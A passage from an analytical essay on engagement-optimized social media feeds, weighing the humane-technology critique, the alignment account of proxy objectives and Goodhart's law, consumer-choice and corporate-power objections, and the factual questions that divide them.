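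The movement also lacked a method for learning what each user values. Harris admitted that people often don't know their own goals. He suggested designing home screens and notification settings around people's reflective judgment instead of their impulses, and Williams expected technology to start from people's own understanding of where they are going. Neither explained how software would acquire that understanding or detect errors in it. In 2021, Milli and colleagues attempted to fill this gap by inferring hidden value from Twitter users' behaviour, but they still had to assume what users meant by clicking one button.

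Without such a method, most of the movement's proposals concerned the interface and the market. Harris wanted phones to deliver notifications in batches, and app stores to give better-designed products a premium section, as supermarkets do with organic food. Since Snapchat could not remove streaks on its own without hurting its business, he looked first to companies such as Apple, which control the phone and don't depend on advertising, and then to governments. Still, in 80,000 Hours' *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media companies*, he and his interviewer agreed that much work remained before there was a reform agenda with some chance of being adopted.

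### One cause for many harms

In 2013 Harris was mainly worried about distraction. The weakest step in the argument is the broader claim he made to the senators six years later, that addiction, distraction, fake news, polarization and teenage suicide "are not separate" and all follow directly from the race for attention.

He proposed a causal chain connecting them: shorter attention spans lead to simpler messages about complicated problems, simple messages divide people, division feeds outrage, outrage isolates people, and isolated people are more vulnerable to conspiracy theories. Each link is plausible but needs its own evidence, and the whole chain is less likely to hold than any single link. If each of the five links had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 17% chance.

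The evidence in the testimony is thin where the argument most depends on it. Harris pointed out that high depressive symptoms among teenage girls rose by 170% between 2010 and 2017, which shows only that the rise coincided with the spread of social media. The Truth About Tech announcement cited a study by Jean Twenge, who found that eighth-graders who were heavy users were 27% more likely to be depressed, but unhappiness may also lead teenagers to use their phones more. On polarization, Harris cited a finding that each word of moral outrage in a tweet raised its retweet rate by 17%. This concerns what people share, not whether reading it makes them more partisan. He also said that YouTube had recommended videos from the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones 15 billion times, more than the combined traffic of four large news organizations. The comparison doesn't work because traffic consists of visits,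 and viewers may ignore a recommendation.

The harms probably arise in different ways, too. Distraction depends on how long people stay, almost regardless of what they see. Any effect on polarization would depend heavily on which posts the system selects. Teenagers might become depressed through lost sleep, bullying or comparing themselves with their friends, all of which could happen on a chronological feed. Switching off autoplay might therefore save people time without changing their politics. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that optimizing for engagement could contribute to several harms, by different routes and in different amounts.

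Harris's account of the root cause has a similar problem. At Stanford he said that companies whose users pay them have business models aligned with those users, and he gave the example of Vimeo, a video site that did not play the next video automatically. Yet Netflix, which built its business on subscriptions, uses autoplay. A company that needs its customers to renew each month may also want them to make a habit of using its service, so ending the dependence on advertising would remove only one of the motives for holding people's attention.

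## The alignment account of the same feeds

Alignment researchers take seriously the possibility that a company could build a harmful feed without wishing to exploit anyone, whereas Harris blamed the business model. Engineers use engagement as a proxy objective because nobody can directly measure what a post is worth to its reader. The system then finds whatever raises engagement, including posts that people click on but don't value. A stronger optimizer, with more data and a larger pool of posts, finds more of these, so the gap between engagement and value grows as the engineering improves.

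This account depends on engagement diverging from value to users when a feed is heavily optimized for engagement, not on users being addicted or designers having studied slot machines.

### Goodhart's law on a feed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a precise version of the argument. In one of their examples, the designer of a feed cares about four things: ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. There is only so much attention and screen space, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Diversity is costly to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer leaves both out and tells the system to maximize the other two. These invented numbers follow the same rules:

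| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy (first two) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Some optimization | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| More optimization | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest possible proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | **14.14** | 14.14 |

Optimizing the proxy at first raises total value from 16 to 20. After that, the proxy keeps rising while total value falls. The last step raises the proxy by 1% and lowers total value by nearly 12%. This is an example of Goodhart's law. An early test would have shown both rising, so a company might trust the proxy for too long.

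Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, everything the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. They also show that an incomplete proxy will eventually push total value below any given level under two conditions. Limited resources must prevent any one good from growing without end while total value stays high, and the omitted goods must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the omitted goods cannot fall below zero, so the damage is limited.

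The theorem applies to a proxy that never changes. The same model allows lasting gains if people keep revising the proxy in response to what has gone wrong. Companies revise their weights, as X did in 2026, so real feeds have some protection against the worst case, but revisions help only if somebody notices what the proxy is missing.

The gap doesn't always grow, either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the goal as the proxy plus an error, and examines how the goal changes as one selects for higher values of the proxy. In some cases the goal keeps improving. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome worsens as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the goal, until further optimization is useless and then harmful. For a feed, hard optimization is fine if the most engaging posts are engaging because people love them, but not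 if it's mostly because they start quarrels. A system that picks a few dozen posts from billions is working at this extreme, so the worry is reasonable, but only data can show which case applies.

### From a forum post to a research field

The alignment account of feeds drew on the humane-technology critique from the start. In May 2019, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon addressed *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* to effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. The post opens by quoting the Center for Humane Technology's warning that technology would exceed human vulnerabilities long before it surpassed human capability. It then describes the problem as one of optimization, with thousands of engineers and a significant share of the world's computing power devoted to raising metrics that were easy to measure but only weakly correlated with what users cared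 about.

They wanted recommender systems to serve what users would want if they had more information and time to deliberate. A user might describe a long-term goal, such as getting fit, in ordinary language. Or a service might send a monthly summary of how the user divided their time between politics, sports and education, and let them choose a different division.

They wanted to work on feeds mainly as practice for aligning much more powerful AI, since billions of users could supply feedback. They also estimated the direct benefit. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time annually. If better alignment improved that time by 1%, the gain would be worth a million years of healthy life each year. The 1% is a guess, and Vendrov wrote that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

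Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that he was unconvinced there was a major problem. The post's evidence for damaged relationships, weaker thinking and radicalization consisted of four links, two of them to news articles. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that this evidence was weak and speculative, but maintaining that their main argument survived. That was reasonable, because even a harmless feed could be much better than it is. But Shah's objection also applies to improvements, because without an identified fault to fix, it is hard to know whether a change will help or hurt.

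Shah also doubted that feeds belonged in the same category as the AI systems that worried him, which would plan in new situations. One of the post's writers replied that some recommender systems already learn, by trial and error, to choose whole sequences of items. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that a feed might change its users' preferences to make them more predictable rests on that possibility.

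Vendrov and Nixon then wrote a paper with three other researchers, although their employer kept their names off early versions. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) found that companies usually fix their feeds in three steps. They identify a problem, such as clickbait; train software to recognize it, often from examples people have labelled; and adjust the ranking to show less of it. This has worked for many problems, but it tackles them one at a time, often after they have spread, and favours those that designers and their friends notice. A fix can also create another problem. A company that switches from optimizing for clicks to optimizing for time in the app may get less clickbait but more compulsive use.

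Stray and colleagues proposed four improvements: better measures of alignment, a role for users and others in designing the system, software that learns people's values through ongoing interaction, and more weight on judgments people make after reflection. For the last, they revived the monthly summary. They noted that the industry already used a version of the idea, the regret test, and cited Nir Eyal, who had taught companies how to make habit-forming products.

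*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues, treated alignment, along with fairness, well-being and human rights, as one of several ways to discuss the same systems. It asked what a feed should optimize for if not engagement, a question the humane-technology critics had mostly left open. One answer, already common in industry, is to survey a few users, train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and rank posts partly by those predictions. Like engagement, the predictions are proxies, so someone has to keep checking them against real answers. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms reported that at least one such model correlated with long-term user retention. Other surveys showed no such link, and there was no clear public evidence either way.

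Since then, more researchers have built and tested their own feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes one that ranks posts by basic human values taken from cultural psychology and lets each user decide how much each value counts. The idea has also reached mainstream research on recommender systems. In *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues call for a shift away from optimizing engagement and list AI safety among the fields they want to involve. The field is still small, though, and their first workshop, in 2025, received 14 submissions.

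### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Milli and colleagues inferred the hidden value of posts on Twitter to build a better proxy. Their data covered three days of notifications selected by Twitter's software. They called their trusted signal, a click on "See less often", the anchor because they used it to interpret all the other signals.

Suppose that 2% of the people who click on an unwanted notification then choose "See less often", and nobody else does. If 0.7% of everyone who clicks chooses it, then 0.7 ÷ 2, or 35%, of the notifications they clicked on were unwanted, and 65% had value. If only 0.14% of those who reply choose it, then 7% of the notifications they replied to were unwanted, and 93% had value. These rates are made up, but the results match the study's estimates of the probability of value, which were 0.65 after a click and 0.93 after a reply.

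The full method also needs a map of which behaviours depend on which others, and an error in that map can change the estimates a lot. People tend to click on a notification before choosing "See less often", probably to find out what it is. When Milli and colleagues left this link out, the estimate for a click fell from 0.65 to 0.32, which made clicking look like evidence against value. They also had to assume that notifications sent at random had no value to anyone and that half of those chosen by the algorithm had value.

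So the method still relies on the designers' judgment, but it moves that judgment from dozens of weights to a few explicit assumptions, which are easier to dispute. Milli and colleagues chose not to judge their measure by its effect on engagement, because it was meant to measure something else. Instead, they checked that the results made sense, for instance that a reply counted for more than a click. That is a fairly weak test, and they did not compare their estimates with what users said they valued.

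### A user with two selves

The anchor method assumes that one kind of behaviour can be trusted. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a company that wants to make its users happy but sees only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, without knowing whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping somebody would take them away.

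In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants. The reflective self gets a value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and after each item there is a probability *q* that its interest continues. Each item also takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. Meanwhile, each item has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, which goes straight to the next item whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* moreishness. On average:

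**items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wanted. The second covers the overrun, when the user gains nothing and loses *W* on every item. With q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, making the content more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
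| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Raising *p* from 0 to 0.8 makes sessions 40% longer and cuts the user's welfare by 80%. A company that maximized session length would stop at about 0.83, where visits are worth nothing to the user. Beyond that point, the user's reflective self sees that a visit would do more harm than good and stays away, so the heaviest users may be the ones who suddenly quit.

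The company could also have reached sessions of 14 items by making the content interesting for longer. Raising *q* from 0.9 to about 0.93, with no moreishness, gives that session length and a welfare of 7. The company cannot tell from behaviour within the session which of the two changes it has made. Even a company with good intentions would have this problem, so the alignment account goes further here than Harris's complaint about incentives.

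For Kleinberg and colleagues, moreish content isn't always bad. Some posts appeal to both selves, like a salad bowl that a host can safely refill, so the effect of autoplay should depend on what plays next. The model optimistically assumes that users correctly predict how long they will overrun. People who underestimate this would keep coming back even though it left them worse off.

It might seem that a recommender system should simply offer whatever the reflective self values most. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, explain why this fails. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service and returned it four months later, unwatched. In their model, people choose by a mixture of enrichment, the lasting value of an item, and temptation, its immediate appeal, and they can always do something else instead. Suppose a user gives enrichment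 a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Thriller | 6 | 6 | **6.0** |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |

If the service recommends only the documentary, the user leaves to scroll and gets an enrichment of 1, but if it recommends the thriller, the user watches it and gets 6. To estimate the two qualities, Anwar and colleagues assume that people care more about enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. Their method beat simpler ones in simulations and on a set of film ratings, but they have not tried it on a live service. They think it suits YouTube or Netflix better than a social feed, where people see a post almost as soon as the system recommends it.

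Users can try to train the algorithm themselves, but this takes work. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working. The streaming service benefits when autoplay runs for longer. Suppose the listener stays for an average of 5 tracks when the service plays calm music and 10 when it plays a favourite artist. By the paper's formula, the service will keep choosing the artist unless the listener rejects that music more than half the time.

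### On whose behalf

None of these methods determines whose value the system should pursue, and alignment researchers disagree about who this principal is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the principal be the user, the designer or the company, and ad revenue is one of the four goods in their example. In 2021 Stray and colleagues wanted recommendations to fit the goals of users, designers and society.

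Those goals can conflict. For example, viewers might enjoy a video that mocks a stranger's wedding speech and not regret watching it, and the company would gain viewing time. One advertiser might welcome the larger audience, while another might not want its brand next to the video. A feed that served its viewers perfectly would show the video even though it humiliates the stranger, who may not even have an account.

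If the company is the principal, the feed fails only when it maximizes engagement at the expense of future profit. Harris's fiduciary argument would make the user the principal instead, but that would still not protect the stranger. It also doesn't settle what the system should do when a user asks for something harmful. The 2022 synthesis raises the question of whether a system that can infer that a user has an eating disorder should refuse that user's request for dieting videos.

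Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers a partial answer. Stray and colleagues think it helps make trade-offs explicit, but someone still has to decide whose preferences count, which options are open and which rights no majority can override. They conclude that no method is value-neutral. In one experiment described in the 2021 paper, the drivers, donors, recipients and staff of a food delivery charity each helped build a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how to match deliveries. Food was distributed better, and people thought the system was fairer. But the charity was small and its members shared a purpose, unlike the users of a global feed.

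Letting each user set the weights, as in the 2025 feed based on human values, at least stops one company from choosing for everyone. It makes the user the principal and leaves other rules to protect everyone else's interests.

### The Netflix engineer's objection

Ted Sanders, who worked on Netflix's recommender system, replied to Vendrov and Nixon that he didn't know what it would mean for the system to be aligned. He was certain people preferred Netflix's and YouTube's recommendations to random ones, so in that basic sense he thought both systems were already aligned. Without a measurement, he couldn't tell whether any change was progress.

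Beating random selection is a weak test of a recommender system. Another commenter, who had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to watching for longer than intended, suggested asking whether users are better off because the recommender system exists at all. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses more realistic comparisons than random choice. It estimates that engagement at Netflix would fall by 4% with an older personalization method and by 12% with a ranking by popularity. The system clearly affects engagement, but the paper makes no precise claim about whether viewers are better off, which was the difficulty Sanders had raised.

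His point about measurement has a good answer. Psychologists measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as quality of life, by checking several kinds of evidence against one another. Milli and colleagues suggest doing the same for value. Researchers can ask whether a behaviour means what they think, since people sometimes "favorite" a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. They can also compare the measure with survey answers and see whether more users complain or leave once the feed optimizes for it. None of these checks is conclusive, but together they can show that one feed serves people better than another.

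*Compass*, a 2026 field study, measured alignment more directly. Users stated what they wanted to see more of and what they wanted to avoid, and the study used a classifier to measure what share of the videos they watched matched those preferences. The classifier still flagged some videos as unwanted in feeds that filtered out unwanted videos, because it used a looser threshold than the filters did. So this measure of alignment is also a proxy, and a company that optimized hard for it would run into Goodhart's law again.

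In a second comment, Sanders objected more strongly that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows, that few of them rate anything, and that controls often fail because nobody uses them. If a feed built on stated preferences made more people cancel, he asked, would that mean they truly preferred not to have Netflix? Shah raised a related worry, that people looking back on their viewing might remove all the "unvirtuous fun" and end up with a service they didn't enjoy. The two-selves model doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the reflective self is right. In that model the reflective self also decides whether to visit, so many cancellations would count against the feed built on stated preferences.

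Sanders added that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so it ought to be aligned with its users if they pay for what they want. That is a better incentive than viewing time, but an imprecise one. In the example above, the user's welfare falls from 5 to 1, but the user keeps coming back because 1 is still better than nothing. Someone in that position could reasonably keep paying every month, and the company would not see the loss in its retention figures.

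## Two opposing views: users get what they choose, and the issue is corporate power

Sanders's remark that people ask for documentaries and then watch crime shows is part of a broader defence of engagement. This defence relies on the difference between revealed preferences (what people's behaviour suggests they want) and stated preferences (what they say they want on reflection). People can praise documentaries without giving up an evening to watch one, so their behaviour may be better evidence of what they want than what they say.

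A single click is weak evidence that a service benefits its user, since a headline can mislead, but repeated visits are better evidence. Someone opening YouTube for the 300th time has 299 earlier visits to judge by, and a service that regularly left people worse off ought to lose them.

Ranking by engagement also requires fewer judgments about how other people should live. Suppose a nurse watches an hour of cake-decorating videos after a night shift. A feed ranked by engagement will show her more of them without anyone deciding whether they are good for her. To rank by something else, someone has to write a survey question, pick a list of values or decide how much her calmer judgment should count. Engagement isn't neutral, because the company chooses which actions to count and how much weight to give each, but it is probably the least paternalistic measure available.

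### Google's defence and the reply on self-control

Maggie Stanphill, a director of user experience at Google, made a version of this argument to the Senate Commerce Committee at the June 2019 hearing where Harris also testified. She said most people's interaction with technology was positive and they could make healthy choices about screen time. For those who struggled, Google offered timers, reminders to take a break and a bedtime mode that turns the screen grey. In written answers after the hearing, Google said it optimized for "user experience" rather than engagement, and that users who stopped trusting it "will go elsewhere".

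Senator John Thune asked whether Google used persuasive technology, which he defined as technology designed to change people's attitudes and behaviour. Stanphill said it did not. But she also said that Google's bedtime mode removes colour to reduce the temptation to scroll, which fits Thune's definition. Senator Richard Blumenthal found the denial "difficult to believe", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Hearing Created a Clash With Google* (2019).

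Harris answered the consumer-choice view by arguing that people who talk about self-control ignore the thousand engineers on the other side of the screen. He distinguished "hot" states, in which people act on impulse, from "cold" ones, in which they reflect. A company that wants permission to use someone's data can have its app ask when that person is rushing to find an address. The person does choose to tap "OK", but the company has picked a moment when that choice is poor evidence of what they want.

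Google's figures support part of this reply. In its US research from March 2019, a third of people had changed, or tried to change, how they used technology because of negative effects. Google also told the Senate Commerce Committee that night-time use fell by 27% among people who used the bedtime mode. It described no comparison group, so the mode may not have caused the whole drop. But turning on a limit is also behaviour that reveals a preference. A man who sets a 30-minute timer in the morning and overrides it at night has revealed two preferences, and engagement data mainly record the second.

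Better data could have strengthened Google's case. Thune asked in writing what percentage of users had turned off YouTube's autoplay, and how much daily viewing had changed since the feature arrived in 2015. Google gave neither figure. It replied that many users turn autoplay off in some situations, and that it would not attribute four years of changes in behaviour to one feature. The second point is reasonable, but Google could have run an experiment far larger than the Chicago study of 76 Netflix viewers.

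The claim that unhappy users will leave is stronger for some services than for others. To show that users have a choice, Google pointed to rival search engines such as DuckDuckGo, which reached a billion searches a month in January 2019. A person can switch search engines alone, but Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist who testified beside Stanphill, said of Facebook that "you kind of have to use it", because its value depends on who else is there. Suppose 20 classmates make all their plans on one app, but all of them would be happier if the whole group left. Anyone who leaves alone misses the invitations, so all 20 may stay, which shows only that they prefer the app to being left out.

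### An old alarm about a new medium

Defenders of consumer choice also point out that people have often worried about new media before. A 2020 review in the libertarian magazine *Reason* calls the Netflix film *The Social Dilemma* "pure moral panic from start to finish". The psychologist Amy Orben gives a more careful account in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), which describes similar concerns about novels, radio and smartphones.

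This history is a good reason not to treat alarm as evidence of harm, since people would probably be alarmed about feeds whether or not feeds were harmful. But it can't show that feeds are harmless. Unlike a novel, a feed also changes for each user according to what previously held that user's attention. Orben's complaint is that researchers start again with each new technology, so useful policy arrives late. She doesn't conclude that people should stop worrying.

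In November 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, responded to the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act. ITIF (2026) calls "addictive design" a made-up category, arguing that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder and nobody can diagnose it. It says that no clinical evidence shows the listed features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television.

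Williams expected almost exactly this response when he advised critics not to rely on addiction. It is a serious objection to the label, and a regulator who uses the word "excessive" needs to say compared with what. One possible answer is "more than the user would have chosen in advance", which would also apply to some late-night reading. But the objection doesn't affect the finding that autoplay lengthens viewing sessions, because that finding doesn't depend on diagnosing anyone with an addiction.

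In a related argument, Nir Eyal's *Indistractable* (2019) says that distraction usually begins with an uncomfortable feeling, such as boredom or anxiety, which people can learn to handle differently. This doesn't fit well with his earlier Hooked model, in which a successful product teaches its users to open it whenever they feel bored. If that model is right, the company helped create the habit of responding to the feeling with an app, even if the feeling is the user's own.

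The legal scholar Mbioh (2025) offers a better-supported version in *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act*. He cites research suggesting that some heavy users are coping with loneliness, depression or anxiety. Removing autoplay would not address the main reason they use social media. He treats features like autoplay as "risk multipliers" that make existing problems worse, and recommends mental-health care and community programmes alongside limits on design.

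Mbioh also finds a contradiction in the Digital Services Act, the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms. As he reads it, the law rests on the assumption that features condition users like Pavlov's dogs, yet it relies on the same users to switch those features off in a settings menu. Harris's distinction between hot and cold states may resolve this, since a person can be impulsive at midnight and sensible the next morning. But that helps only if people find the menu and their choice still holds the next time they are impulsive. Mbioh also sees a place for having attention-seeking features off by default, which would require less effort from users.

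### Who owns the feed

Critics of corporate power think that focusing on users' habits misses the main problem. In 2018 Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel wrote a *Guardian* essay, which Pocket republished as *Why Silicon Valley Can’t Fix Itself*, about the Center for Humane Technology and its allies, whom they called tech humanists. They say that the tech humanists mainly propose better design, and they note that the center's advisers included the president of Lyft and Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook.

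Tarnoff and Weigel's central claim, quoted by the forum user runcifex (2018) in *Nothing to lose but their personal data siphons*, is that a few corporations own people's digital lives and "strip-mine them for profit". They regard this as a political problem and argue that describing it in terms of health, with design as the cure, turns it into a personal one. They expected companies to welcome such criticism, make superficial changes and end up stronger. *Cyborg Discourse is Useless*, a blog essay from The Frailest Thing that disputes some of their philosophy, says they are almost certainly right about this.

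Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School uses the history of Google to explain why good intentions wouldn't be enough. Her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for a business that turns people's experience into data, uses the data to predict their behaviour and sells the predictions. As The Economist summarizes her account, Google's founders warned in a 1998 paper that search engines funded by advertising would be biased against the needs of consumers. Then the dotcom crash of 2000–01 forced them to make a profit, and Zuboff uses Google's patent applications to trace its turn to surveillance. If founders who had described the danger could not avoid it, teaching designers about ethics is unlikely to protect other companies from it.

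Zuboff's later paper, *Surveillance capitalism or democracy* (2022), makes the broader claim that disinformation, corporate control over AI and other apparently separate crises all follow from the same economic operations. This claim is harder to defend because each harm needs its own evidence. Harris's similar claim about the race for attention has the same weakness.

Maria Farrell, a writer who has long worked with digital-rights groups, asks who gets to lead the criticism. In *The Prodigal Techbro* (The Conversationalist, 2020), she compares Harris, Williams and McNamee to the prodigal son in the New Testament, who wastes his inheritance and comes home to a feast while his dutiful brother gets nothing. She wishes them well and thinks such men are generally thoughtful, but she objects that former insiders receive book deals, funding and moral authority while people who saw the problem from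 the start remain "all but unemployable". One of her examples is Gus Hosein, who had worked on technology and human rights for more than 20 years. Farrell sees a moral hazard in this, because people who can take the money and repent later have little reason to refuse it.

This suggests why Harris's movement emphasized some remedies over others, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about autoplay. Longreads' *Can Tech Become Ethical If It Learns to Be Mindful First* (2019) reports that the audience for his April 2019 presentation included co-founders of Pinterest, Craigslist and Apple, vice-presidents of Google and Facebook, and several venture capitalists. In the agenda he presented that spring, Harris said that only about 1,000 people needed to change what they were doing. Critics of corporate power would agree with that number but object that several billion other people have no say.

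### Harm to people who never chose the product

Rashida Richardson, then director of policy research at New York University's AI Now Institute, turned this critique into proposals for the Senate Commerce Committee. She argued that a few companies build systems affecting hundreds of millions of people, and that their incentives and interests shape those systems. She named three risks: data that carry old inequalities into new decisions, products designed to benefit the company without regard for harm to others, and secrecy that keeps outsiders from checking the data or the products.

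Her example of costs to others was Waze, a navigation app that Google owns. It sent motorway traffic down residential streets that were not built for it, which led to more accidents. A driver who saved ten minutes got what they wanted, but the residents had never agreed to the extra traffic. This is a problem for the other three positions, because the app respected its users' choices, need not have exploited any weakness, and could have been perfectly aligned with the driver. Someone has to represent the residents, and a better button or a better model of the driver would not do that.

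Richardson made seven recommendations, including requiring companies to give up trade-secret claims that block oversight and to publish an assessment of a system's likely effects before releasing it. She also wanted Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it from 1972 to 1995. When Wolfram and others discussed keeping a human in charge of algorithms, she warned against giving a junior employee that role and then blaming them for a system they did not design, and said responsibility should rest with those who set the goals.

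By then Harris was closer to this position than Tarnoff and Weigel's description of the movement suggests. He fully supported four of Richardson's recommendations, including the published assessments, though he said he was not an expert on all of them. He also told senators that fiduciary law would make the platforms' advertising model illegal. In another proposal, he compared platforms to energy companies, whose regulators had separated profit from the amount of energy sold. A platform would keep its earnings from a basic level of use, and earnings from any further use would fund other media and research. This proposal would change how the companies earn money without changing who owns them.

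Changing the owners would not settle what a feed should optimize for. A public broadcaster or a users' cooperative would still have to rank posts. Breaking up the companies could make matters worse if Harris is right about the race for attention, because ten small video apps would have as much reason to add autoplay as two large ones.

Wolfram suggested a form of competition that might avoid this. The platform would keep the posts and the advertising, while independent companies would offer different ways of ranking the posts. Each user would pick one, and could switch without losing their connections on the platform. Users would also choose in advance, perhaps when they were calmer than they are while scrolling. Some would still choose the ranking that keeps them up latest, but it would be easier to argue that this was their own choice.

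### Repeating the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, has a different complaint about the critics. Vinsel (2021), in *You're Doing It Wrong*, says it is mostly good that so many people now write about technology's problems. But he coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the industry's inflated claims and presents them as threats. The writer Cory Doctorow makes a similar point about advertising. According to Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Doctorow mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps advertising to investors. A company that sells ads benefits when people believe it can control behaviour, so critics who make that claim may help it sell more ads.

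At the 2019 hearing, Harris cited Facebook's "loyalty prediction", which tells advertisers when a customer is about to abandon a brand, to show how well platforms know people. That is a sales claim, and he gave no evidence of how well the product worked. He also cited an IBM study in which computers predicted with 95% accuracy that someone would quit their job. If 5% of employees quit, a program that always predicts "will stay" is also 95% accurate, so the figure means little by itself. Richardson warned the same senators about the gap between marketing and performance, using IBM's Watson as her example. IBM had promoted Watson as a way to improve patients' outcomes, but internal documents showed that it had recommended unsafe cancer treatments.

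Zuboff is open to the same charge. In *Packaging and scholarship*, HIIG's summary of one of her talks, she describes corporate plans to "automate remote control human behavior at scale". Companies may well have such plans, but the plans may not work. Doctorow's *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, written in answer to her book, blames unchecked monopoly instead of extraordinary powers of persuasion. He also thinks that trauma and material hardship make people vulnerable to conspiracy theories. Because the two disagree about whether the persuasion works, they favor different remedies. Doctorow attacks monopoly, while Zuboff, in The Economist's summary, considers action against monopoly insufficient.

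The charge weakens evidence from companies' promotional claims, though those claims can still be true. The kind of influence claimed also matters, because persuading someone to change their vote is much harder than getting them to watch one more episode. The Chicago researchers measured that smaller effect directly, so their result doesn't depend on Netflix's claims about itself.

Harris replied along these lines in the Senate, acknowledging that people found phrases such as "crawling down the brain stem" overblown but saying that the techniques were subtle and ordinary. When someone tries to delete a Facebook account, he said, the site shows the faces of friends who will miss them, choosing those most likely to change the person's mind. This can keep some people from leaving without mind control, and a small effect adds up across two billion users. This is a good answer for the modest version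 of his argument, but it does not support his statement that algorithms had taken control of two billion people's thoughts.

The charge applies less to the alignment account of feeds, which requires the system to be good at finding posts that raise engagement, an ability companies can measure directly. A feed could fill people's evenings with things they don't value without changing any of their opinions. The charge is a stronger objection to the claim that feeds reshape users' preferences to make users more predictable, because that claim assumes feeds have real power to change people. It also applies where alignment writers borrowed language from the humane-technology critics, as Vendrov and Nixon did in the opening of their post.

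Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* extends the charge to warnings about future AI, presenting fears of machines that turn everyone into paperclips as another form of criti-hype. Companies do have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but AI systems have also become far more capable, so the source of a warning doesn't settle whether it is right. Vinsel's 2024 essay, discussed in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, complains instead that critics prefer to focus on hyped new technologies over those already causing harm. That complaint applies to researchers who study feeds mainly as practice for more powerful AI, but not to criticism of the feeds themselves, which billions of people already use.

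### The facts in dispute

Some of the quarrel among the four positions is about values, such as how far anyone should protect adults from their own habits. Much of the rest depends on questions of fact:

1. Would people choose something very different on reflection? Defenders of consumer choice expect a small difference between what people watch and what they would endorse. The humane-technology critique and the alignment account both need a large one.
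2. How much heavy use do the design and the ranking cause? Harris thinks a great deal. Eyal and Mbioh give more weight to boredom, loneliness and distress that people bring with them.
3. Do feeds change what people want and believe, or mostly predict it? Harris and Zuboff credit them with great influence, and Vinsel and Doctorow suspect that much of it is salesmanship.
4. Can users leave without losing much? If they can, their staying is decent evidence that they are satisfied. If their friends keep them there, it isn't.
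5. Could a company adopt a better objective and stay in business? Many alignment proposals assume that it could. Harris doubts it without outside rules, and Tarnoff and Weigel expect the present owners to make only superficial changes.

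## Does engagement ranking leave users worse off?

A feed can show people posts they would not have chosen, keep them on the app longer than they want, or make them less happy. The first can happen without the second, and both can happen without the third. Each therefore needs a different experiment, even though Harris told the Senate that the harms of technology are all connected. Researchers can compare two rankings and ask users about each to find out whether people would have chosen the posts. They can offer people a way to cut down and see whether they take it, which tests whether people use the product more than they want to. They can also pay some people to stop using it to find out whether use harms them.

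Isolating the effect of a feed's ranking requires comparing it with a different ranking. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranked feed, but also notifications, event invitations and messages from friends, and any of these losses could change their mood.

Researchers usually express the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people or posts differ. If 100 people line up from least to most happy, a gain of 0.1 SD moves the person in the middle up about four places.

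### Do people want the posts the algorithm picks?

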